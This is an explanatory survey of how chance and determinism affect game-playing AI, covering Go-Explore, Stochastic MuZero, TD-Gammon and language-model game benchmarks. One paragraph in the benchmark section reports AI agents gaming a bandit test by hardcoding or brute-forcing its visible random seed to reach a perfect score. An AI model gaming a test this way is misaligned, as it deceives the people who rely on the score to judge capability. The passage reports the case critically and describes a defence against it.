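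*Go-Explore* (2019) describes a method with two phases. In the first, the program shrinks each screen to a very coarse image and treats screens that then look alike as the same place. For every place it has reached, it saves the emulator's state and the best route there. It then repeatedly picks a place, restores the saved state and explores from there with random actions. Restoring the state means it doesn't have to play its way back to the edge of the explored area each time. An ordinary learning program does, and a random action along the way often kills its character.

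The first phase produces a fixed list of actions, much like the Brute's. In the second, a neural network learns to reproduce the result even when the game doesn't unfold exactly as it did in the first. Training begins near the end of the recorded route and moves the starting point earlier as the network improves.

Critics objected that Uber's method worked because the game was deterministic, as The Register (2018) reported. They questioned the comparison with earlier results, because Uber's first tests used random idle frames at the start, while some of the earlier results came from the harder sticky-actions version. They also objected to the method itself, because a robot in the real world cannot restore a saved state.

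Go-Explore's developers answered the first complaint with new tests that used random starts and sticky actions. The trained network averaged 43,763 points, and a version given extra information, such as the character's position, averaged 666,474. A memorised list of actions could not have achieved these scores, so the final network was responding to the screen.

On the second complaint, they argued that randomness in testing and randomness in training are separate requirements. If engineers have a simulator, they may use its conveniences to find a solution, provided that the final policy can handle randomness. This is reasonable for robots that train in simulation. But Machado and colleagues had recommended sticky actions during training too, and they scored programs on games played during training. Go-Explore's score therefore doesn't show that it explores better than programs that never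 restore a state, because it solved an easier exploration problem. A 2021 version could instead use a trained policy to return to a chosen place, so it could handle randomness throughout training.

The developers also acknowledged what they called the busy-highway problem. A program that explores a deterministic simulation may find that the quickest way across a highway is to run at one exact moment. This works every time in that simulation, but it's a bad strategy to learn from if the traffic varies.

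### Mistaking luck for skill

Some programs that learn from recorded games treat an action as good even when the high score that followed came from luck. They learn to predict which action a player took, given the situation and the final score. To make such a program play well, users give it a high score as a target, and it chooses the actions that went with high scores in the records. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, which uses the same kind of neural network as language models.

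In a deterministic game this is sound, because a recorded high score proves that those actions produce it. Paster and colleagues (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how it fails when chance helped to produce the score. They use a small gambling game with one safe action and two gambles. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Action | Possible results | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | +1 every time | +1 |
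| Small gamble | +1 or −3, equally likely | −1 |
| Big gamble | +10 with probability 0.2, otherwise −5 | −2 |

The records come from a player who chose each action equally often. A program that has learned these records perfectly will choose action a, when asked for score R, with probability

P(a | R) = P(R | a)·P(a) / Σ_b P(R | b)·P(b).

If someone asks for 10, the program always takes the big gamble, because no other action ever earned 10. It then averages −2, which is worse than the −2/3 it would average by choosing at random.

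Asking for a realistic score helps but doesn't solve the problem. The safe action always earns 1 and the small gamble earns 1 half the time, so a request for 1 leads to the safe action with probability 2/3 and the small gamble with probability 1/3. Since the small gamble averages −1, the overall average is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3, which is less than the safe action alone would earn. More records of the same kind would not help, since the program already knows the probabilities exactly. It chooses actions by how likely they are to have preceded the requested score, when it should choose the action with the best average score.

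A game's randomness can come from the opponent. Paster and colleagues built a version of Connect Four, in which players drop pieces into columns and try to line up four. The first player can force a win with perfect play. The opponent plays perfectly except that it occasionally fails to block the rightmost column. Stacking four pieces there wins quickly if the opponent makes that mistake, so some of the recorded wins come from a bad strategy that happened to work.

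Their remedy, ESPER, groups recorded games by what the player did, not by how chance events turned out. It then replaces each game's score with the average for its group. In the gambling example, there would be one group for each of the three actions, with average scores of 1, −1 and −2, and a request for a score of 1 would always lead to the safe action.

### Determinism in benchmarks for AI agents

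The same questions arise again in benchmarks for language-model agents, which browse websites, use software tools and write programs. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) argues that these benchmarks have too much randomness. Web pages change and online services respond differently between runs, which makes results hard to reproduce and long plans likely to fail. The paper proposes building deterministic environments for agents.

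*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) tests web agents on ten fully deterministic simulated sites. Its designers plan to release all 1,800 tasks, including the correct solutions and the random seeds (the starting values from which a computer generates its "random" numbers). This would make the tests easy to repeat, but developers could also train agents on the answers.

*DynamicMCPBench* (2026) replays recorded responses from software tools so that an agent's score does not depend on the day of the test. An agent may take the recorded steps in a different order, but any request without a counterpart in the recording returns an error. A completely new approach therefore fails, even if it would have worked with the live tools.

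Randomness that an agent can predict gives little protection against success like the Brute's. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a task where agents had to write a program that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards, balancing trying new options against using the best one so far. The test generated its random numbers from a visible seed. One agent wrote the seed, 42, into its program. Another tried about 200,000 seeds until one reproduced the first round, then calculated the hidden rewards and picked the best option every time. The score rose from about 0.4 for an honest solution to a perfect 1.0.

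Reproducible tests can still include chance. Experimenters can record the random numbers and reuse them for every agent, as long as no agent can learn them beforehand. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* recommends drawing seeds from a cryptographic source with too many possible values for an agent to search.

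## One learning method in 2048, backgammon and Go

Sticky actions add chance to a game without changing the rest of it. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) instead keeps one learning method and changes the game. It tests Stochastic MuZero on 2048, which has chance but no opponent, on backgammon, which has both, and on Go, which has an opponent but no chance. The program's predecessor, MuZero, cannot represent chance, so comparing the two on the same game gives a fairly clean estimate of how much a model of chance helps.

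### How MuZero models a game

MuZero builds on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself. AlphaZero's tree search used the real rules to work out where each move led, but MuZero has to learn a model to use in their place. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports that MuZero still reached superhuman strength in all three games.

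The thesis *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) describes the learned model as three functions. The representation function turns the current observation, such as a Go board, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action and returns the next hidden state. The prediction function estimates the value of a hidden state and gives a probability for each move. The search looks ahead by applying the dynamics function repeatedly and evaluating the results with the prediction function.

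The dynamics function returns one next state for each action, which is correct in Go. In 2048, the new tile can be a 2 or a 4 in any empty cell, so a slide that leaves k cells empty can lead to 2k different boards.

MuZero copes with this better than one might expect, because a hidden state can represent all the possible boards at once. It can carry their average value, which is what the player needs to judge the slide it has just made. The difficulty comes at the next move, when the search has to pick one action for all those boards.

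In the stone game, the player must clear four stones in three moves, and an attempt to take two works 40% of the time. Suppose a model like MuZero's has learned, from games of random moves, how often each sequence of three actions succeeds. The best sequence that starts with an attempt at two succeeds 40% of the time, and so does the best one that starts by taking a single stone. A search with this model therefore rates the two openings as equal. But a player who can react to the result of the first move succeeds 49.6% of the time after attempting two, and only 40% after taking a single stone.

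Training on games by a good player causes a different error. After attempting two stones, a good player goes on to play a single stone only if the attempt worked, so that sequence always wins in the records. The model then gives it a 100% chance of winning, as if the player could choose whether the attempt works. A similar error occurs in Paster and colleagues' gambling example. However, MuZero searches again after every real move, so, like FF-Replan, it can react to bad luck that it failed to foresee.

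### Adding chance to the model

Stochastic MuZero splits each transition into two steps (Schrittwieser, 2022). The player's action first leads deterministically to an afterstate, the position after the move but before the chance event. In 2048, this is the board after the slide and before the new tile appears. In backgammon, it is the board after one player has moved and before the other rolls the dice. A chance outcome then leads to the next state.

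The model needs two more functions for this. One computes the afterstate from a state and an action, and the other predicts the afterstate's value and the probability of each chance outcome. The dynamics function now takes an afterstate and a chance outcome as inputs.

The search tree alternates between decision nodes, which represent states, and chance nodes, which represent afterstates. *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (Mononofu, 2022) sets out the steps of a simulation. At a decision node, the program picks the action with the highest value of

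Q(s, a) + c·P(a | s)·√N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is the average result and N the visit counts, as in UCT. P(a | s) is the probability the prediction function assigns to the action, and c is about 1.3. At a chance node, the program samples an outcome from the learned probabilities. When it reaches a new node, it uses the network's value estimate instead of playing the game out. The rest of the search works as in ordinary MCTS. After 100 simulations in 2048, or 1,600 in backgammon, the program chooses a move based on how often it visited each one.

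In the stone game, the attempt at two now leads to a chance node with separate branches for success and failure. The search can choose a different action on each branch, so with an accurate model its estimate approaches the correct 49.6%.

The program also has to learn what the chance events are. During training, an encoder network assigns one of 32 codes to the observation that came next. The dynamics function receives this code, so training favours codes that help to predict what follows. The afterstate function learns to predict, before the event, how likely each code is. During a search there is no future observation to encode, so the program draws codes from these learned probabilities. Ozair, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Vector Quantized Models for Planning*, had already combined learned codes with a search over both actions and the environment's responses. Thirty-two codes are enough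 for 2048 and backgammon. A 2048 board has at most 15 empty cells after a slide, and a 2 or a 4 can appear in any of them, which gives 30 possible outcomes. Two dice have 21 distinct rolls.

Schrittwieser also looked at the outcomes that the trained models predicted. The Go model had come to use only one, while the backgammon model used 21, the number of distinct rolls of two dice. This is good evidence that the program had learned to represent the dice rolls, although the count alone doesn't show whether it had also learned that a given double is half as likely as a given non-double.

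### What the comparisons isolate

HyperAI's *2048 On 2048*, a leaderboard of published results, lists rounded average scores in 2048 of 300,000 points for MuZero and 500,000 for Stochastic MuZero. A version of AlphaZero with a perfect simulator of the game also averaged about 500,000. Merging two tiles earns the value of the new tile, so building a 32,768 tile from 2s earns 14 × 32,768 points, or about 459,000. A game that ends with 16,384 and 8,192 as its largest tiles earns a little over 311,000. The difference between MuZero's and Stochastic MuZero's averages is therefore roughly equivalent to one more doubling of the largest tile.

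In backgammon, Stochastic MuZero's main opponent was GNUbg Grandmaster, a setting of the program GNU Backgammon that searches three turns ahead and examines several million positions on average. Schrittwieser reports that Stochastic MuZero outperformed it with a far smaller search. The games did not use the doubling cube, which lets players raise the stakes. In Go, Stochastic MuZero performed as well as MuZero. Synced's *DeepMind & UCL's Stochastic MuZero Achieves SOTA Results in Complex Stochastic Environments* (2022) adds that it matched or outperformed AlphaZero.

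| Game | Stochastic MuZero compared with | Result | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2048 | MuZero | about 500,000 points to 300,000 | whether the model includes chance |
| 2048 | AlphaZero with a perfect simulator | both about 500,000 | learned model or real rules |
| Backgammon | GNUbg Grandmaster | Stochastic MuZero stronger | training, evaluation and search |
| Go | MuZero | equal | extra machinery that Go does not need |

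The two 2048 comparisons suggest that MuZero fell short because of the form of its model. Learning the rules cannot have been the main obstacle, because Stochastic MuZero learned them too and scored about as well as the program that had a simulator. Stochastic MuZero's extra network capacity could have helped by itself, but it brought no gain in Go.

The backgammon result is weaker evidence about the effect of chance, because GNUbg is a different program in almost every respect. No comparison isolates the effect of an opponent. Backgammon and Go differ in much more than the dice, and DeepMind's settings also differed between games, with 20 million training steps for 2048 and 8 million for backgammon.

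In a separate implementation, Stochastic MuZero only marginally outperformed MuZero in 2048 and began to struggle when the game contained more randomness, according to *LightZero* (2023), a benchmark of MuZero-style programs. The advantage may depend on long training or on details of the implementation, so the gap of 200,000 points doesn't show how much programs lose in general by ignoring chance. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* puts Stochastic MuZero's original average at about 510,000 points and describes it as comparable to other learning methods, although Schrittwieser calls the result superior to earlier programs, which used the known rules.

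### TD-Gammon

Self-play had already worked very well in backgammon in the early 1990s, when chess programs depended on deep search. In backgammon, two players race their pieces in opposite directions along a track. Landing on a lone enemy piece sends it back to the start, and several pieces together can block the way. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) describes a neural network that learned to evaluate positions by playing both sides.

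The network starts with random weights, so its first games are nonsense and can last thousands of turns. After each turn, it adjusts its weights w by

w(t+1) − w(t) = α·(Y(t+1) − Y(t))·Σ λ^(t−k)·∇Y(k), summed over k = 1 to t.

Y(t) is the network's estimate of the result at turn t, and ∇Y(k) is the direction of change in the weights that would raise its estimate at turn k. If the estimate rises from one turn to the next, the formula raises the earlier estimates as well. The factor λ, between 0 and 1, makes the correction smaller for turns further back, and α sets the size of the step. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Y(t+1).

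With only the raw board as input, a network with 40 hidden units reached the level of Neurogammon after 200,000 games. Neurogammon was Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and used hand-designed features. Adding those features to the self-taught network produced TD-Gammon, which surpassed every earlier backgammon program. These are its results against some of the world's best players:

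| Version | Games | Net points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

The trend is encouraging, but the samples are small. Every game changes the score by at least one point, so the standard error over 40 games is at least 1/√40, or about 0.16 points per game. The last result is therefore consistent with either a loss of 0.3 points per game or a clear advantage for the program.

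Experts relied more on rollouts, in which a computer plays out each candidate move thousands of times with different dice rolls. For some opening rolls, TD-Gammon's rollouts favoured moving a back piece over the riskier play that experts had long preferred. Letting the program judge its own moves is somewhat circular, but players who tried the new opening did well in tournaments, and it soon became standard.

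TD-Gammon did this with very little search. Version 1.0 evaluated only the positions it could reach with its current roll, and later versions looked two turns ahead. Deep search was impractical because each turn has 21 possible rolls and about 20 legal moves per roll. Two turns of backgammon can therefore play out in about 176,000 ways, compared with roughly 1,200 in chess. The dice made search harder but may have made learning easier.

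### Did the dice make learning easier?

Tesauro suggested several ways dice could help a network learn from self-play. Dice lead the players into positions they would not otherwise reach. In a deterministic game, self-play can settle into a narrow range of positions and produce a bad strategy that happens to work against itself, as researchers had seen in checkers and Go. Dice also help games end, even between random players, because pieces only go backwards when the opponent hits them. In a deterministic game, two random players might repeat the same moves forever, and the network would never receive a result to learn from.

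Dice may also make the values of positions smoother and so easier to learn. The two-player stone game shows the effect. This table gives the probability that the player to move wins with perfect play on both sides:

| Stones | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chance | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attempts at two work 40% of the time | 1 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.508 | 0.492 |

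Without chance, adding a stone can turn a certain win into a certain loss. When chance is added, win probabilities soon settle close to one half as the number of stones grows, so even a rough approximation has a small error. But the difference between good and bad moves also shrinks. With eight stones, trying to take two wins 50.8% of the time and taking one wins 46.9%, whereas without chance the right move always wins and the wrong one always loses.

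TD-Gammon had the same difficulty. Its estimates were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more, but choosing between good moves often requires finer distinctions. Tesauro's explanation is that the candidate moves lead to similar positions, so the network makes nearly the same error on all of them and still ranks them correctly.

Backgammon may suit this learning method partly for reasons that have little to do with dice. A program that chooses moves using a simple weighted sum of facts about the board, such as which pieces stand alone, plays better than a typical human beginner. The network learned this kind of sum first and refined it later. Tesauro expected such a sum to work less well in chess and Go, where the value of a piece depends more on the others around it.

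In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) tested how much the learning method mattered by replacing it with a much cruder one. They began with a champion network whose 3,980 weights were all zero, added random noise to create a challenger and let the two play. If the challenger won three games out of four, they moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's. The networks played games in pairs, with the same dice and the order of play reversed, to reduce the effect of luck. After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program, and their best networks won about 45%.

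They concluded that self-play and the character of backgammon deserved more credit than Tesauro's algorithm. In a further experiment, networks learned less by training against a fixed opponent than by training against the current champion, which was about as strong as they were. They also played out many positions 200 times each. While the two sides could still hit each other's pieces, the probability of winning usually stayed between about 15% and 85%, so almost every move could affect the result.

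Pollack and Blair argue that randomness alone is not enough. Monopoly also has dice, but an early lead tends to grow, leaving the losing player little to learn from. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not train a network on Monopoly or on backgammon without dice, so they could not separate the effect of the dice from that of the rest of the game.

Tesauro's reply, *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, disputes the claim that the crude method had done about as well. His 1992 networks did substantially better against Pubeval than Pollack and Blair's did. He suggested that random changes had found only the weighted sum and missed the more complex relationships. If so, their experiment shows that backgammon has a first stage that almost any method can learn, but it does not explain how TD-Gammon reached master level.

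AlphaZero and MuZero later showed that self-play can master deterministic games, so dice are not essential to its success. Tesauro had expected such games to need an outside source of noise, and Mononofu's pseudocode includes one, giving random noise a 10% weight in the move probabilities at the root of the search. But AlphaZero and MuZero also search far more than TD-Gammon did, so their success doesn't show how much the dice contributed to TD-Gammon's.

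### Learned models of chance since 2022

*λ-models* (2023) later proved that learning the model and the values together, as MuZero does, gives biased results in stochastic environments, even when the model could represent the environment exactly.

A coin toss shows how training can favour the wrong model. Suppose heads is worth 1 and tails 0, and training penalises the squared difference between the value of an outcome drawn from the model and the value of the actual outcome. A correct model's draws differ from the real toss half the time, so its average penalty is 0.5. A model that always predicts a value of 0.5 has a penalty of only 0.25. Stochastic MuZero's encoder should reduce this problem, because it gives the dynamics function a code for the event that really happened.

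Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) show in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that the family of training losses that includes MuZero's does not always recover the correct model and values, and they propose corrections. They also find that a deterministic model can be enough to predict values accurately, though a well-calibrated stochastic model still has advantages. This fits the stone example, where one hidden state could encode the correct average but could not support a different reply to each outcome.

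By 2026, researchers were using these programs to study games. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) measures the puzzle's difficulty with Stochastic Gumbel AlphaZero, which combines chance nodes with more efficient training. What is difficult for the program may differ from what is difficult for people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, still describes standard MuZero as strongest when there is little or no chance, and suggests wireless networks as a use for the stochastic version.

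Hidden cards can also look like random events to a player, as Schrittwieser points out, but they require more than chance nodes. For Leduc poker, a small poker game, Mononofu's pseudocode adds a second network that learns an average of the program's strategies during training. The program mostly follows this average strategy and uses the tree search for about a tenth of its play.

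## Language models playing Sokoban and 2048

Stochastic MuZero trained on 2048 for millions of steps, whereas a language model can start playing as soon as it reads the rules in its prompt. Researchers can therefore test the same model on different games and compare the results. *lmgame-Bench* (2025), which Hu, Huo and colleagues (2026) presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, does this with 13 models and six video games. One is Sokoban, a deterministic game in which mistakes have severe consequences. Another is 2048, in which new tiles are random but players can recover from most mistakes.

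### Rules, scoring and help

In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them. A box pushed into a corner stays there, and if the corner is not a target, the player can no longer solve the level. The benchmark score is the total number of boxes on targets across levels, counted until the first such deadlock.

In 2048, equal tiles merge when they collide, and the player earns points equal to the value of the new tile. The game stops when ten moves in a row change nothing. The benchmark converts the points P to a score of 10 × log₂ P, so the score rises by ten each time the points double. A score of 128 therefore represents about seven times as many points as random play's score of 100.

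The models can receive three kinds of help. A perception module replaces the screenshot with a text description of the board, such as "Box at (2,3)", taken from the game's own data. A memory module lists recent boards and moves, with short comments written by OpenAI's o3. A reasoning module lets a model think at length before it moves, if the model supports this.

These are some of the scores with and without the perception and memory modules. Most are averages of three runs, but o1 and o3 played only one game of 2048 in each condition because of the cost. The last column converts the 2048 score with the modules back into approximate points.

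| Player | Sokoban, no help | Sokoban, help | 2048, no help | 2048, help | 2048 points, help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 128.2 | 128.0 | 7,100 |
| o4-mini | 1.3 | 5.3 | 97.6 | 120.6 | 4,300 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 4.3 | 120.5 | 117.3 | 3,400 |
| o1 | 0 | 2.3 | 128.1 | 128.9 | 7,600 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 2.3 | 114.2 | 113.3 | 2,600 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 70.4 | 106.7 | 1,600 |
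| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 44.6 | 106.0 | 1,600 |
| Random play | 0 | – | 100.4 | – | 1,050 |

In Sokoban, the models struggled mainly to read the picture. Adding only the perception module raised o4-mini's score from 1.3 boxes to 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 1.0 to 6.0, while adding only the memory module improved neither.

In 2048, memory mattered most, but only for the weaker models. Without help, Llama 4 Maverick's score corresponds to about 22 points and GPT-4o's to about 130, far below random play. The most likely explanation is that they kept repeating a move that changed nothing until the game stopped, which a random player hardly ever does. The memory module alone brought Llama close to random play and GPT-4o above it. Across the ten models tested with and without help, help raised the average 2048 score by 17.8. The whole gain came from five models, and the other five models'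 scores changed by about three at most.

### Does chance explain the difference?

GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick never pushed a box onto a target in Sokoban, but with help they beat random play in 2048. The games differ in many ways besides chance, so these results don't establish that language models cope with chance better than they plan.

One difference between Sokoban and 2048 is how much a mistake matters. Suppose a Sokoban level needs 30 pushes and any wrong push makes it unsolvable. A player who gets each push right 98% of the time solves the level 55% of the time, and at 90% accuracy only 4% of the time. A player with the same error rates in 2048 would lose some space on the board but could usually continue. Tolerance for mistakes is separate from randomness, as FF-Replan's success in Blocksworld showed.

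The scoring also favours 2048. Any merge earns points, and random play produces some merges but almost never solves a Sokoban level. *ProAct* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses different Sokoban levels and a more lenient score, the average number of boxes on targets per level. Qwen3-4B, a small model, averages 0.39 on this measure. Some of the zeros in the table might have been small positive numbers under the same scoring.

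Whether the models seem better at Sokoban or 2048 depends on the baseline. They look better at 2048 when the baseline is random play. But their 2048 scores look poor next to strong play, because Stochastic MuZero's 500,000 points would be about 189 on the benchmark's scale, and o3's 128 is less than a third of the way from random play to that score. Lmgame Bench's *Leaderboard* lists raw scores of 7,120 for o3 and 7,580 for o1. Neither model can have built a 1,024 tile, because doing so earns at least 8,192 points even if every new tile is a 4.

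Newer models did not improve in both games. On the leaderboard, GPT-5 scored 11 boxes in Sokoban, against 8 for o3, but only 5,771 points in 2048. This is weak evidence of a decline, because o3 played only one game of 2048 and o4-mini's scores had a standard deviation of about 1,100 points over three games. The prompt's wording also matters, since o4-mini averaged 4,432 points with one sensible prompt and 3,680 with another.

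In Yu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 had the best Sokoban score, 1.89 boxes per level, and earned 4,040 points in 2048. Claude Sonnet 4.5 placed 1.06 boxes per level but earned only 167 points in 2048. A 2048 game also ends after ten invalid moves in a row, so Claude's low score may come from the same repetition problem and not from the game's randomness.

Hu and colleagues tried to work out what each game measures by predicting models' rankings on it from their rankings on other tests. Rankings in language, physics, vision, mathematics and coding predicted the Sokoban ranking well (a correlation of 0.93) and the 2048 ranking poorly (0.25). I would not rely much on either figure, because the researchers fitted six parameters to only eight models, and the correlation for 2048 rose to 0.73 with a different choice of five categories.

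Neither benchmark compares a model's play in normal 2048 with its play when the coming tiles and their positions are shown in advance, a test that could isolate the effect of chance. A strong search program could also play both versions to measure how much the advance information helps.

### Playing by hand and writing a program

Even in a game without chance, a model that plays through text has to keep track of the board. *SokoBench* (2026) identifies this as the main difficulty in Sokoban. Models that described a level for a conventional planning program often got the direction right but the number of moves wrong. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 34% of puzzles with corridors 90 to 100 cells long, and 40% with the help of planning agents. Models did very well on shorter corridors.

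A model can avoid this bookkeeping by writing a program that plays for it. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), two models had to improve a weak 2048 program. Both added expectimax search, and their programs averaged 30,257 and 65,085 points on the eight games available during development. The coding agents in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) wrote programs that had one second of computing time per game and averaged between 79,000 and 132,000 points on new games. A large network trained specifically for 2048 averages 625,377 points.

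These programs scored roughly 4 to 19 times as much as o3 did by choosing each move itself. The models are newer than o3, so not all of the gain comes from the switch to programs. *AutoHarness* (2026) offers a closer comparison, with a maximum reward of 1 in each game. GPT-5.2, at high reasoning effort, earned 0.745 in 2048 and 0.867 in Sokoban by choosing moves itself, while a policy written as code earned 0.912 and 0.850. Code was a clear advantage in 2048 but made little difference in Sokoban. A model that scores low when choosing its own moves in 2048 may therefore be able to formulate a method that averages over chance events, but unable to carry out thousands of calculations in words.

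### What models learn from game training

Hu and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on simplified games and then tested it on other tasks. One copy practised Sokoban with a single box on a 6 × 6 board. Another practised Tetris on a 4 × 4 board with two kinds of block and no rotation. Training rewarded progress and charged a small penalty for each action. These are the success rates in percent:

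| Task | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6 × 6 | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Sokoban, 8 × 8 | 5.9 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| Tetris, one kind of block | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Tetris, two kinds of block | 4.7 | 5.1 | 14.5 |
| Blocksworld, described in sentences | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, written as a list | 17.9 | 32.7 | 21.5 |
| Blocksworld, drawn as a table | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
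| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Database queries (BIRD) | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |

Sokoban training more than tripled the success rate in Blocksworld when the prompt showed the blocks in a table, but had no effect when the prompt described them in sentences. The model may have improved more at reading grids than at planning. It did not improve at mathematics, and it got worse at database queries. The gain on the larger Sokoban board could be due to chance, since each rate comes from 256 attempts.

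Most of the apparent improvement in Sokoban came from learning to cope with the prompt's format. The prompt required the model to write out its thinking before each answer, which made the untrained model worse at some tasks. The untrained model solved 11.3% of the small Sokoban levels this way and 21.1% when it could answer directly. Training with direct answers raised its score only to 24.6%. In WebShop, the untrained model succeeded 37.9% of the time when it answered directly, twice the rate that the Sokoban-trained model reached with written thinking.

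Hu and colleagues raise this objection themselves in their conference slides, *Lmgame Bench*. They answer that in some tasks the game-trained model also outscored the untrained model using its better format. The Blocksworld tables support this, since the untrained model scored 12.8% when answering directly, compared with 29.5% after Sokoban training. So some transfer is real, but it is narrower than the table suggests.

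Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on both 2048 and Sokoban. They searched ahead using the real game, had a model compare some of the continuations, and condensed the comparison into a short explanation for Qwen to learn from. They then trained Qwen with reinforcement learning, using random playouts to estimate how good each position was. Its 2048 score rose from 721 points to 4,504, above GPT-5's. Its Sokoban score rose from 0.39 boxes to 0.94, about half of GPT-5's. Random playouts may suit 2048 better because a random player keeps earning points there but almost never finishes a Sokoban level. Qwen also improved on a 3 × 3 version of 2048, from 187 points to 464.

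### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

Models that play Sokoban or 2048 in these benchmarks know the rules, but in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, they have to discover them. The model sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It isn't told what the actions do or what counts as winning.

The player must therefore explore, build a model that predicts the effects of actions, and work out the goal, as well as plan. Later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones, so a player who misunderstands the rules can pass an easy level and then struggle on later ones.

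The ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Their rules are fixed but unknown to the player, so the uncertainty resembles hidden information more than chance. Mistakes are also less serious than in Sokoban. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that a player can restart the current level at any time, using one action.

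A program can score well on a deterministic game by memorising moves, as the Brute did on Atari. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on all 25 of its public games by replaying human recordings. Official scores for leading models therefore come from 55 other games that ARC Prize keeps private.

The score rewards taking fewer actions. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a, the model scores (h/a)², with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and taking ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so the last level of a five-level game is worth a third of the total.

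Ten members of the public tried each game, and the baseline is roughly the median number of actions among only those who completed the level. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people finished each one.

When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Results* shows how quickly that changed:

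| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The benchmark can no longer separate the best models, although many smaller ones still score under 10%. GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

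As in *lmgame-Bench*, the software around the model made a large difference. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard set-up, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes. It reached 99.9% in a second set-up, where it could keep its private reasoning from turn to turn and compress long histories. The model was the same, so the 37-point gap reflects how it retained what it had learned. The scores near 100% in the table probably come from the second set-up, since GPT-6's does.

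Researchers disagree about why the first scores were so low. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated five of the public games with short strings of text in place of grids, keeping the logic as close as possible to the original. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the private games, cleared every level of all five without being told the rules. This suggests that the grids caused much of the difficulty. ARC Prize had argued that perception was not the limit, because Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one public game when it used special software, with the game's images unchanged. But that software let the model run code to extract information from past screens, so it may have helped with perception too. The text games were also adapted from the easier public set, and clearing a level is less demanding than clearing it efficiently. Even so, Gemini's success shows that a model could score below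 1% and still be able to discover rules.

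## GTBench: language models in board games, dice games and card games

Sokoban and 2048 are single-player games. GTBench, a benchmark from 2024, has language models play two-player games against conventional programs and against each other. Duan and colleagues found that the models lost almost every match in deterministic board games but roughly broke even in most games with chance or hidden information. The two groups of games differed in much more than chance, but Duan and colleagues concluded that language models fail at deterministic games and are competitive at probabilistic ones.

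### Ten games and one score

Four of the ten games are deterministic and have no hidden information: tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Nim and Breakthrough, in which players race to the far side of a small board. The other six are Pig, Kuhn poker, Liar's Dice, a sealed-bid auction, a negotiation and the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. The Prisoner's Dilemma involves no chance, but Duan and colleagues grouped it with the probabilistic games in their results.

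Each pair of players played 50 matches and took turns going first. In nine of the games, the main opponent was an MCTS program with 1,000 simulations. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it was tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

The benchmark's score is called normalised relative advantage:

NRA = (S_model − S_opponent) / (S_model + S_opponent),

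where S is a player's total over all matches. In games that the benchmark classes as zero-sum, a win adds 1 to the total, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. A model that wins a share p of its matches then scores 2p − 1, so 1 means that it won every match, 0 that the players were even and −1 that it lost every match. In the other games, S is the sum of the rewards that the player earned.

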